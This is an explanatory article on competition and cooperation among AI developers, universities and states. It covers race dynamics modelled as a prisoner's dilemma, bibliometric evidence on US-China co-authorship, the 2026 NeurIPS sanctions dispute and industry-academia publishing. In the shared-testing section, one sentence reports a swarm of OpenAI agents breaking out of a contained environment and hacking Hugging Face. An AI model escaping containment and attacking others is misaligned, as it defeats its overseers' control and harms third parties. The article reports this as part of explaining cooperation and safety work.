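# Collaboration and competition in artificial intelligence research, and their effects on safety

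## Who competes and who cooperates in AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and study computer systems that perform tasks for which people use intelligence, such as translating a text or writing a program. Companies, universities and governments do or fund this research. They compete for results, staff, customers and national advantage. They also write papers together, use one another's software and sometimes let outsiders test their systems.

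Many researchers worry that competition makes developers less careful. (A developer is an organisation, usually a company, that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones.) A developer that expects a rival to release first may spend less time checking its own system, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what they are competing for, and people use "AI race" to describe several different contests.

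### The participants and what they want

Companies now build almost all of the best-known systems. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities made five together, a university made one, and other organisations made two. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released the most (19), followed by Google (12) and the Chinese group Alibaba (11). The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or citations, so the list is not a full count and would include little work from, for example, a university laboratory that trains small models to read medical scans.

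Universities once had a larger role in building leading models. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of work in 2012, came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, who published how it worked. Cost explains much of the change since then. Stanford HAI estimates that training AlexNet emitted 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, emitted about 72,816 tons. Emissions are a crude proxy for computing, but a seven-million-fold difference leaves little doubt that university groups can't afford to train a frontier model. Developers have also become less open. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size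 of several of their largest models.

Universities compete mainly for grants, staff and credit for publishing results first. Companies compete for the same staff, and also for customers, investors and computing power. Few companies supply that computing power. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stanford HAI's estimate, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The largest AI companies also face pressure from investors. Connor Martin's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the heads of both companies called for slower development.

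States want economic growth and military strength, and they also compete for AI researchers and developers. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Some governments also run institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, that test developers' models and have no products to sell.

### Four kinds of competition

Competition in publishing is the oldest of these contests and probably the mildest. Research groups compete for credit, and a group that publishes second can still read the first group's paper and build on it.

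Competition in products has higher stakes but usually no fixed end. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI, describes what the first company to market may gain: patents or secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to hardware, data and researchers before these become scarce. But latecomers can use the pioneer's research for free, and they know more about what customers want and regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, in which case companies have less reason to trade caution for speed. They also point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race, where each keeps trying to stay ahead of the others.

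Competition between states can be open-ended in the same way. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the dominant view in American politics at the time as a wish to keep a general technological advantage over China. They distinguish this from a race to artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. To think the second race worthwhile, a government has to believe that the first superintelligence would bring a very sudden jump in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and that it would defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

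Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, would call only that last contest, for a single decisive lead, a race. They argue that a race needs a defined goal, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. The goal in this case is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. For convenience, "race" here will mean any competition in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving later. This broader definition includes some product markets but not others.

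Politicians and companies often conflate these contests. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most capable people across cognitive tasks. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Companies stand to gain from the confusion. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes technology firms invoking the contest with China in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings to support aims ranging from military partnerships to lighter regulation. A company's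 rush to release a chatbot reflects product competition and is weak evidence that any government would gamble on superintelligence.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Cooperation also takes several forms. One is co-authorship, in which researchers from different institutions or countries write a paper together. Co-authorship leaves a public record, so most statistics about collaboration in AI are based on publications.

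Organisations can share tools and open models without an agreement between them. A developer publishes its software, or the weights of a model (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and anyone may run or modify them, including competitors it has never dealt with. Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, though most of them matter little. Some 207,000 have ten or more stars, which users give to mark approval.

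In shared testing, one organisation lets another examine its system or what went wrong with it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a post-mortem of the incident.

Developers or states can cooperate by promising to limit their AI development. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. More recently, some people have called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Under these proposals, several companies would observe limits together.

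Co-authorship and open tools may speed up research without making anyone more careful, so frequent joint publication can coexist with a severe lack of caution. Shared testing and agreed limits directly affect caution, and neither requires companies to stop competing. Askell and colleagues stress that firms can agree to maintain their spending on safety while competing on everything else, though competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from colluding against customers, limits what they may agree to.

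### How an outsider can observe caution

Caution here means the time, staff and computing power a developer devotes to making a system safe or checking that it is, and the developer's willingness to delay or withhold the system. Askell and colleagues also include willingness to abandon a project. Outsiders cannot see willingness, so they have to rely on the available signs of it, all of which are flawed.

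The simplest measure of a developer's safety effort is how many days or weeks testers get with a model before its release, though this time can also shrink for harmless reasons, such as better testing software. The staff and computing power assigned to safety show what a developer gives up, because it could have used them to build a more capable model. But companies seldom publish these figures in a form that anyone can check. OpenAI once promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI broke this promise, and note that it disbanded the team in 2024.

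Stanford HAI finds that developers rarely report how frontier models score on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency about such models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. These findings measure disclosure, and a developer might test thoroughly without publishing anything.

Delayed or withheld releases are perhaps the most telling sign, since they cost revenue, but the motives behind them are hard to separate. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers. This lets a developer cut off users who misuse the model, and also stops competitors from copying the weights. A delay may come from a safety finding, a shortage of chips or a product that does not work yet. Outsiders can trust a change more when it appears in several of these signs at once.

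### Externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

Even without competitors, a developer can have too little reason for caution, because some of the harm it risks would fall on others. A cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever caused it is called an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of more than 8,000 Volkswagens recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians as well as buyers at risk. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders unless law or reputation makes them bear the cost. Liability is not enough for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

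Competition adds a separate problem, and the usual way to describe it is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each a deal. Whatever the other does, each suspect is better off confessing, yet both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adapt the game to the pace of AI development, in order to set out a view that they go on to reject. With their numbers, and with two developers who can either be careful or rush, it looks like this (higher is better):

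| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing in either case. The same reasoning applies to B, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

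Mutual rushing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. It is the only one in this table, since either developer would gain by abandoning mutual caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the general condition, which is that rushing alone must beat mutual caution, which must beat mutual rushing, which must beat being careful alone (here 4 > 3 > 2 > 0).

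Such a dilemma between companies can benefit others, as when a price war lowers prices for customers. But when companies compete by being less cautious, outsiders bear part of the risk, so the externality and the dilemma both encourage too little caution. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company becomes less cautious because the others are or might be, and all end up worse off than if they had all stayed cautious.

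It might seem that the two developers simply need to trust each other more. In this table trust does nothing. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. Using the rule that Askell and colleagues give, A should be careful only if

3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 2, and no probability is that high. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A does better by rushing.

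So the payoffs have to change, and the most important comparison is between rushing alone (4) and mutual caution (3). If any developer that rushes faces a penalty *f*, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers, the payoff from rushing falls to 4 − *f* against a careful rival and 2 − *f* against a rival that also rushes.

- If *f* is below 1, nothing changes, and both still rush.
- If *f* is between 1 and 2, mutual caution becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual rushing remains one too. With *f* = 1.5, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. Trust now matters a great deal.
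- If *f* is above 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the other does, and the dilemma is gone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the order of the effects matters more than the exact thresholds. A moderate penalty turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, and a large one removes that problem as well. A reward that raised the payoff for mutual caution from 3 to above 4 could achieve the first effect equally well.

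If only the 2s change to −1, so that disaster follows when both developers rush, mutual caution is still not an equilibrium. Each developer would now rather be careful than join a rival in rushing, but each still does best by rushing alone. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one rushes and the other is careful. Fear of disaster supports mutual caution only if each developer expects to suffer from a disaster even when it rushes alone.

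Katzke and Futerman think that states racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it believes the other will. A technology strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control, so winning alone is worth less than it looks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) formally model two states and vary the harm from losing control. They find that as this harm increases, the race becomes first a game of trust and then one in which both states pause out of self-interest.

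Martin writes that AI companies seem to view slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Taken literally, that description fits a trust dilemma better. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would rush even with that assurance, so only a commitment that also bound the company itself would help.

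## How much countries collaborate on AI research

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but fewer than one would expect from how much each country publishes with foreign partners. Both findings come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. Much of the disagreement about whether AI research is splitting into rival blocs comes from people applying different measures to similar papers.

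### How to measure collaboration

Any count depends on which papers are included as AI research. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) uses papers that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, labels as artificial intelligence or machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Papers on computer vision or speech recognition are included only if they also have one of those two labels. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024.

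These choices change the totals a great deal. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) counts almost two million AI papers in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2021. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that the research technology company Digital Science, using its own database, found about 60,000 worldwide in 2024. That is fewer than the yearly average in the OpenAlex count, even though that average goes back to 1990, when the field was small.

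Totals for joint American and Chinese papers vary as well. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted more than 46,000 over a decade, or roughly 4,600 a year, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Another count put the 2021 total at 9,660. Growth over the decade may explain part of the gap, but different definitions of AI probably explain more. The 2021 figure is also five years old, so it doesn't describe current collaboration.

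To count international collaborations, databases assign papers to countries by the addresses of the authors' institutions, not by nationality. If a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes a paper with an American colleague there, the paper counts as purely American. This matters more in AI than in most fields. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American output of top AI papers as authors from the United States do. Counts also depend on where borders are drawn. Gallo and colleagues treat Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a paper by researchers in Beijing and Hong Kong counts as international.

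When a paper has authors in several countries, full counting credits each country with the whole paper, so the countries' shares add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting divides the credit among them. In Hung's example, a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Full counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States 4/6 and the other two 1/6 each. Fractional counting is better for comparing countries' output, but it does not settle how to credit a researcher who holds posts in two countries, and OpenAlex may not treat such cases consistently.

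Judging whether a tie between two countries is strong also requires something to compare it with. Suppose countries A and B each publish 4,000 AI papers a year, of which 1,000 have co-authors from exactly one other country. A and B write 300 of these papers together. Some years later, every country publishes three times as many papers, but A and B write only twice as many together.

| | First year | Later year |
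| --- | --- | --- |
| All papers by A (and by B) | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| International papers by A (and by B) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Papers by A and B together | 300 | 600 |
| Joint papers as a share of A's papers | 7.5% | 5% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 250 | 750 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The chance baseline is the number of joint papers expected if countries chose their partners at random. Each international paper has two places, one per country. If country A has 1,000 international papers in the first year, and country B holds 1,000 of the 4,000 places held by countries other than A, then a quarter of A's papers, or 250, should be with B. If the actual number is 300, A and B work together more often than expected. If A's international papers and the other countries' places all triple in a later year, B still holds a quarter of those places and the baseline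 rises to 750, so 600 joint papers would be fewer than expected.

A newspaper could therefore accurately report that collaboration between A and B has doubled, that it has shrunk by a third as a share of output, or that it has gone from stronger than chance to weaker than chance.

### What the records show

China's output has grown so fast that it affects every other figure. By Hung's fractional count, its share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, although the 2025 figure is provisional because databases add papers late. The combined share of the United States and the 27 European Union countries fell from over 57% to under 25%. A country's share can fall even if it publishes more papers every year.

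Gallo and colleagues ask how collaboration has changed relative to chance. For each year they build a co-authorship network, a graph whose points are countries, with a link between any two that published a paper together. The weight of a link is the number of joint papers. They then generate 500 random networks for the same year. On average, each country keeps its number of partner countries and its number of international collaborations, but who works with whom is otherwise random. The strength of a tie is

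*z* = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks.

Adjusting for how much each country collaborates overall can reverse a ranking. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France, and Tunisia wrote only 52. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and about 5% of Italy's, so Tunisia's tie with France was stronger by this measure.

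Gallo and colleagues count two countries as significant partners if their *z* averaged more than 2 between 2017 and 2021. The United States had 46 significant partners, spread over four continents, and China had 17, although the two countries had similar numbers of international collaborations. China's partners were mostly neighbours or countries with old ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China were not significant partners of each other. They had written more papers together than any other pair since 2008, and the number kept rising, but the number expected by chance was larger and rose faster. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. The gap between the actual and expected numbers has been growing since 2000, long before the current restrictions began.

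The label "not significant" is limited evidence here, because the main version of the model cannot identify a significantly weak tie between two large countries. The number of joint papers between them varies so much across the model's random networks that its standard deviation is about as large as its average. Even two large countries with no joint papers would therefore score only about −1, short of the −2 that mirrors the threshold for a strong tie. The widening gap is better evidence. Gallo and colleagues also find it when they correct for this variation, and a third method, which keeps each country's total exactly fixed, supports their overall findings.

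They conclude that China and the United States "are holding back" on collaboration, but that doesn't quite follow. China's growing domestic output can't explain the gap, because the baseline excludes domestic papers, though new foreign partners could. If Chinese researchers start writing many papers with colleagues in Pakistan and Vietnam while working with Americans as much as before, the expected number of joint papers with Americans rises and the tie with the United States looks weaker.

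In AI research, the United Kingdom and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved closer to China and away from the United States, though India and the United States still collaborate more than would be expected by chance. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, follow the story up to 2025. They apply network analysis to 1.4 million publications from Web of Science, a commercial database, and divide the period into four phases:

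- From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- From 2010 to 2016, China rose and the network acquired two centres.
- From 2017 to 2021, collaboration peaked despite growing political strain.
- From 2022 to 2025, the network went through what they call "strategic bifurcation".

Some researchers find that China now publishes the most AI research, while the United States keeps more structural influence. They think political decisions increasingly shape who works with whom.

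Counts from a single conference show much less change. Will Knight of WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to go through papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. According to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, he found collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories in 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 (2.7%), compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%). If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three, so the share appears to have been steady, though the data cover only two years.

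Li and colleagues report that international collaboration fell sharply in machine learning, while in computer vision the proportion of papers with authors in several countries rose to 40%. Across the five subfields of AI they compare, ties between China and the United States made up about 12.4% of international collaboration in 2020–2024, more than ties between any other two countries. In machine learning, they made up only about 8%.

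They also count pairs of co-authors, and by this measure international collaboration in most subfields peaked in 2010–2014 and then fell. The two measures can diverge because teams have grown. A paper with three authors, one of them abroad, contains three pairs of authors, two of which cross a border. With two more domestic authors, it would contain ten pairs, four of which cross a border. The paper would be equally international on the first measure, but the share of cross-border pairs would fall from 67% to 40%. Li and colleagues' machine learning figures warrant some extra caution because the recorded share of papers with industry partners fell steeply in the same years, and missing affiliations in the database would lower both figures.

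Researchers can report bifurcation, decades of polarisation and a steady conference share at the same time partly because their studies cover different periods. Gallo and colleagues' collaboration data end in 2021 (they follow citing papers until 2023), so their results can neither confirm nor contradict a split that began in 2022. For the years both studies cover, Gallo and colleagues measure collaboration differently from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues can describe 2017–2021 as a peak, while Gallo and colleagues can describe the same years as part of a long divergence, because the number of joint papers rose more slowly than chance would predict, as it did for the invented countries A and B.

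The studies also cover different populations. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and researchers who publish there may have stronger reasons to keep a good foreign partner than the average author in a database of 1.4 million papers. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, covers 74 technologies and more than seven million papers, so its finding is about much more than AI. Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, a Digital Science press release, that China was still the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in data up to 2024. China could keep that position even while its lead over other partners shrank.

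Joint work between the two countries probably kept growing until at least 2021, though it lagged behind their collaboration with other countries, and it probably hasn't collapsed since. The evidence on whether it has fallen since 2022 comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Whether policy caused the changes

Several United States policies might discourage joint work with China. Between 2018 and 2022 the Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. ASPI writes that the initiative at first mainly prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties when applying for federal grants. The government has also restricted visas and attached conditions to research funding.

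Timing alone is poor evidence that these policies had an effect. Li and colleagues cite an earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index, which found that joint American and Chinese AI publications grew fourfold between 2010 and 2021 but by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. They take the slowdown as a sign that political tension was shrinking collaboration, but it also coincided with the pandemic, which closed borders and laboratories.

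In *The Securitization of Science*, a draft conference paper, Wagner (2026) tests whether security policy deters international collaboration. If it does, collaboration should fall most in fields with both civilian and military uses, which worry governments most. She compares how the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors changed across scientific fields after 2018. The share fell in every field, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, engineering and physics, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Wagner concludes that policy made collaboration harder without driving researchers out of the sensitive areas. In her view, scientists gave up ties of little value and kept the ones that mattered to their work.

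Most of the overall fall is arithmetic. By Wagner's counts, China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025, and purely domestic papers rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. That leaves roughly 140,000 international papers in the first year and 230,000 in the last, an increase of nearly two-thirds. (Wagner describes the growth in total output as 54%, but her own figures imply 117%, so the draft may still contain errors.)

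Wagner's comparison between fields is suggestive, but it doesn't compare each field with its own earlier trend, as a proper test would. She does not discuss this weakness. She reports that the international share in the sensitive fields rose over the longer period from 2008 to 2022. Since it fell after 2018, it must have been rising before then. In dentistry and psychology, the share fell over the longer period. A field whose share was rising and then fell by four points may have departed further from its earlier trend than one whose share was already declining and then fell by ten. Wagner does say plainly that her data can't be used to attribute any change to a particular policy.

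Wagner also looks for signs that Chinese researchers have changed how they describe their work. In samples of computer science abstracts from before and after 2018, "jamming" became about half as common in papers with a Chinese affiliation, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample. She takes this as evidence that authors avoid sensitive words. But "face recognition", a synonym, fell by about 31% in both groups, and words with possible military uses became more common overall in the Chinese papers than worldwide. "Drone" rose more than sevenfold. The samples contain only 4,000 and 5,000 papers, so rare words can appear or disappear by chance.

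Evidence about people is stronger than evidence about papers. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in outcomes for an affected group with the change for a similar unaffected group, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. As tensions rose, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and 10% more of them left than would have otherwise.

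Scientists in China also cited American research less often, although American citations of Chinese work did not change on average. These estimates cover all of science and measure the effect of the tensions as a whole, not of visa limits or prosecutions separately. They still make it likely that politics has affected collaboration, since students who never come to an American laboratory can't later write papers with the people there.

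In March 2026, a dispute over NeurIPS showed how a legal restriction can directly affect researchers. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and has to obey American sanctions law. The 2026 handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more organisations than the conference had to exclude. Baptista reports for Reuters that earlier rules had barred only organisations on one US Treasury list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The United States has put hundreds of Chinese companies and universities on its trade blacklists, so the new policy looked like a ban on much of Chinese AI research.

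Chinese scientific bodies responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers and providing services to NeurIPS, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended conferences. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that two more societies protested the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference, and announced that papers accepted there in 2026 would not count as representative work in CAST's evaluations.

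The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and says it never intended to restrict anyone beyond what the law requires. A boycott would have badly damaged the conference. Chinese institutions presented more papers than American ones in 2025, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

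The broad exclusion lasted only a few days, and the law had not changed. The exclusion's effect on joint papers is still unknown because the 2026 conference takes place in December. The episode suggests that research security involves other institutions as well as governments. Cautious lawyers at a private foundation came close to imposing a much wider ban than the government had asked for, and part of the retaliation came from institutions that control Chinese scientists' funding and careers.

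### Whether joint papers have more impact

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) argues that collaboration between the two countries improves research. If so, losing it would harm research in both. The raw citation figures are consistent with the paper's argument. Wagner reports citation impact relative to the world average for papers of the same field and year, so 1 is average. China's international papers scored between 1.72 and 1.86 in 2018–2022. The score for its purely domestic papers rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 by 2024–2025.

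Comparisons of citations between joint and domestic papers are subject to selection bias. Researchers with strong records find foreign partners more easily, and people probably work across distant time zones only on projects they think are promising, so these papers might have attracted many citations anyway. Matching each joint paper with a domestic paper by similar authors doesn't account for the quality of the original idea, which no database records. Joint papers also have an audience in two countries, which can bring more citations even if the research is no better.

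Whetsell and Yang (2026), in *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations*, try to estimate how collaboration and research performance affect each other. They use data on 172 countries from 1993 to 2022 and a model in which countries form and drop ties while their citation performance also changes. High-performing countries attract more partners, and countries that are more central in the network go on to perform better. Selection therefore explains part of the link between collaboration and performance, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

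Their results on distance help to explain why. Performance matters more in choosing distant partners and less in choosing partners who share a language, plausibly because researchers know less about distant colleagues and rely more on visible measures such as citations. The benefits of a central position are smaller for remote countries and larger for those that share a language with many others, presumably because good communication makes joint work more productive. The United States and China are far apart and mostly speak different languages, so selection on performance would be strong and the benefit of a central position smaller. This extrapolates from a study of whole countries and all scientific fields, so it can't support a numerical estimate.

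Collaboration probably improves joint American and Chinese AI papers, but by less than the difference in citations suggests. Citations also don't show how much of this work concerns safety.

### What co-authorship misses

Migration can change the count of international papers even when the same people keep working together. If a doctoral student from Beijing writes with her adviser in California, their papers count as American. If she takes a job in Beijing and they continue to work together, their papers count as international. The statistics then show more collaboration between the countries, although the United States has lost a researcher. If she stays and works only with people in California, her papers show no Chinese involvement, so a fall in the number of Chinese students can reduce the exchange of ideas more than the count of joint papers suggests.

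Companies with offices in several countries also make collaboration between countries harder to measure. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* describes a company that recruited at NeurIPS 2025 and has offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing. If colleagues in Seattle and Beijing write a paper together, it may count as collaboration between countries even though all the work was done within one company.

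Researchers also exchange ideas through open models. Knight's analysis for WIRED found that Llama, a family of open models from the American company Meta, featured in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2025. This is not far below the 141 papers with both American and Chinese laboratories, and it covers only one company's models. Counting only co-authored papers would miss most of this exchange. But downloading a model doesn't create a personal relationship, so it gives researchers no one to contact when something goes wrong.

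Unpublished work is the largest gap in the statistics, since the companies that build the most capable systems now disclose little about them. Hung suggests that the American share of papers has fallen partly because researchers have moved from universities to company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. The statistics also omit military and classified research. They might hardly change if American and Chinese frontier developers stopped exchanging ideas, or quietly began to exchange more.

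Wagner points out that the data don't show when a researcher decides against approaching a foreign colleague for fear of an investigation or a visa refusal. The published record therefore gives only a lower bound on the amount of collaboration that policy has discouraged.

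## How much companies, universities and safety researchers collaborate

Companies often publish their AI papers with universities. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 (9.3%) had both academic and company authors and 18,353 had no company author, which leaves fewer than 300 that companies wrote alone. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a study by Färber and Tampakis (2024) that compared about 72,000 university papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 company papers. Joint papers were only about 5% of that collection, but they again outnumbered the papers from companies alone.

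### Who writes the joint papers

Publication databases often omit AAAI and IJCAI papers or the authors' addresses, so Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted the addresses from the papers themselves. They counted all institutions except companies as academic, including government laboratories and nonprofits.

The share of joint papers stayed roughly level until 2017, rose to a peak around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. A few institutions had a large effect on these figures. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers over the whole period and the Alibaba Group had 544, while Google had only 57. Alibaba's joint papers fell from 137 in 2021 to 61 in 2023, while Microsoft Research Asia's rose from 79 to 101, so Alibaba may account for much of the recent decline.

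Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese, and the other two were Carnegie Mellon and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Papers from AAAI and IJCAI therefore provide little evidence about how American universities work with frontier developers. They do provide evidence of contact between China and the United States that is left out of counts of international papers. Microsoft Research Asia, which is based in China, writes many papers with Tsinghua and Peking universities, and these can be counted as purely Chinese even though an American company employs some of the authors.

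Since about 2012, around 80% of joint papers have had an academic as first author. In AI, the first author usually does most of the writing. Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that universities lead these collaborations, at least in publishing. But a first author's affiliation doesn't show who chose the problem or paid for the computing.

### Why companies publish, and why they might stop

Through joint research, companies gain access to new academic knowledge and academics learn which practical problems need solving. A joint project also lets a company work with a doctoral student before deciding whether to hire her, and can give the student computing power that her university can't afford.

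*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers reached the study's threshold for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may fund more promising projects, so this doesn't show that their money makes research better.

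It is less clear whether companies change what academics study. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those with no company author. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced sample, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the two kinds of paper seem to cover similar subjects. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that AI research, especially by companies and their partners, was concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods. Both findings could be correct if universities have moved towards the same topics as companies.

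A company has to weigh these benefits against the help a paper gives its competitors, who can use a published training method immediately and for free. This disadvantage is fairly small for a company that earns its money from advertising and does AI research on the side, but much larger for one that sells access to its models. Academics have their own reasons to publish, so a company that wants to keep a method secret also has to choose its collaborators carefully.

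Some evidence suggests that companies have been publishing less at conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas identified industry funding from papers' acknowledgements and found that the share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels, as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral mostly have. Li and colleagues' figures on industry partners in machine learning are less certain but suggest the same trend.

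Competition between chatbot companies is hard to blame for the declines in industry funding and joint papers, because both began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022 and Yamauchi and Katsurai's end in 2023, so neither dataset covers how companies behaved after chatbots became a large business.

Published papers have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The proportion of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, developers stopped releasing the training code for most notable models. Companies may be sharing code for the work they publish while keeping their most valuable work out of conferences, which would explain both trends. The best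 evidence of growing secrecy is therefore how little developers disclose about their leading models. Competition is only one possible reason for this secrecy, since developers may also worry about misuse.

### The size and geography of safety research

A company might be more willing to publish safety research than other research, because it loses less when a rival copies a way to prevent harm than a way to build a better product. But estimates of how much safety research exists depend heavily on how it is defined.

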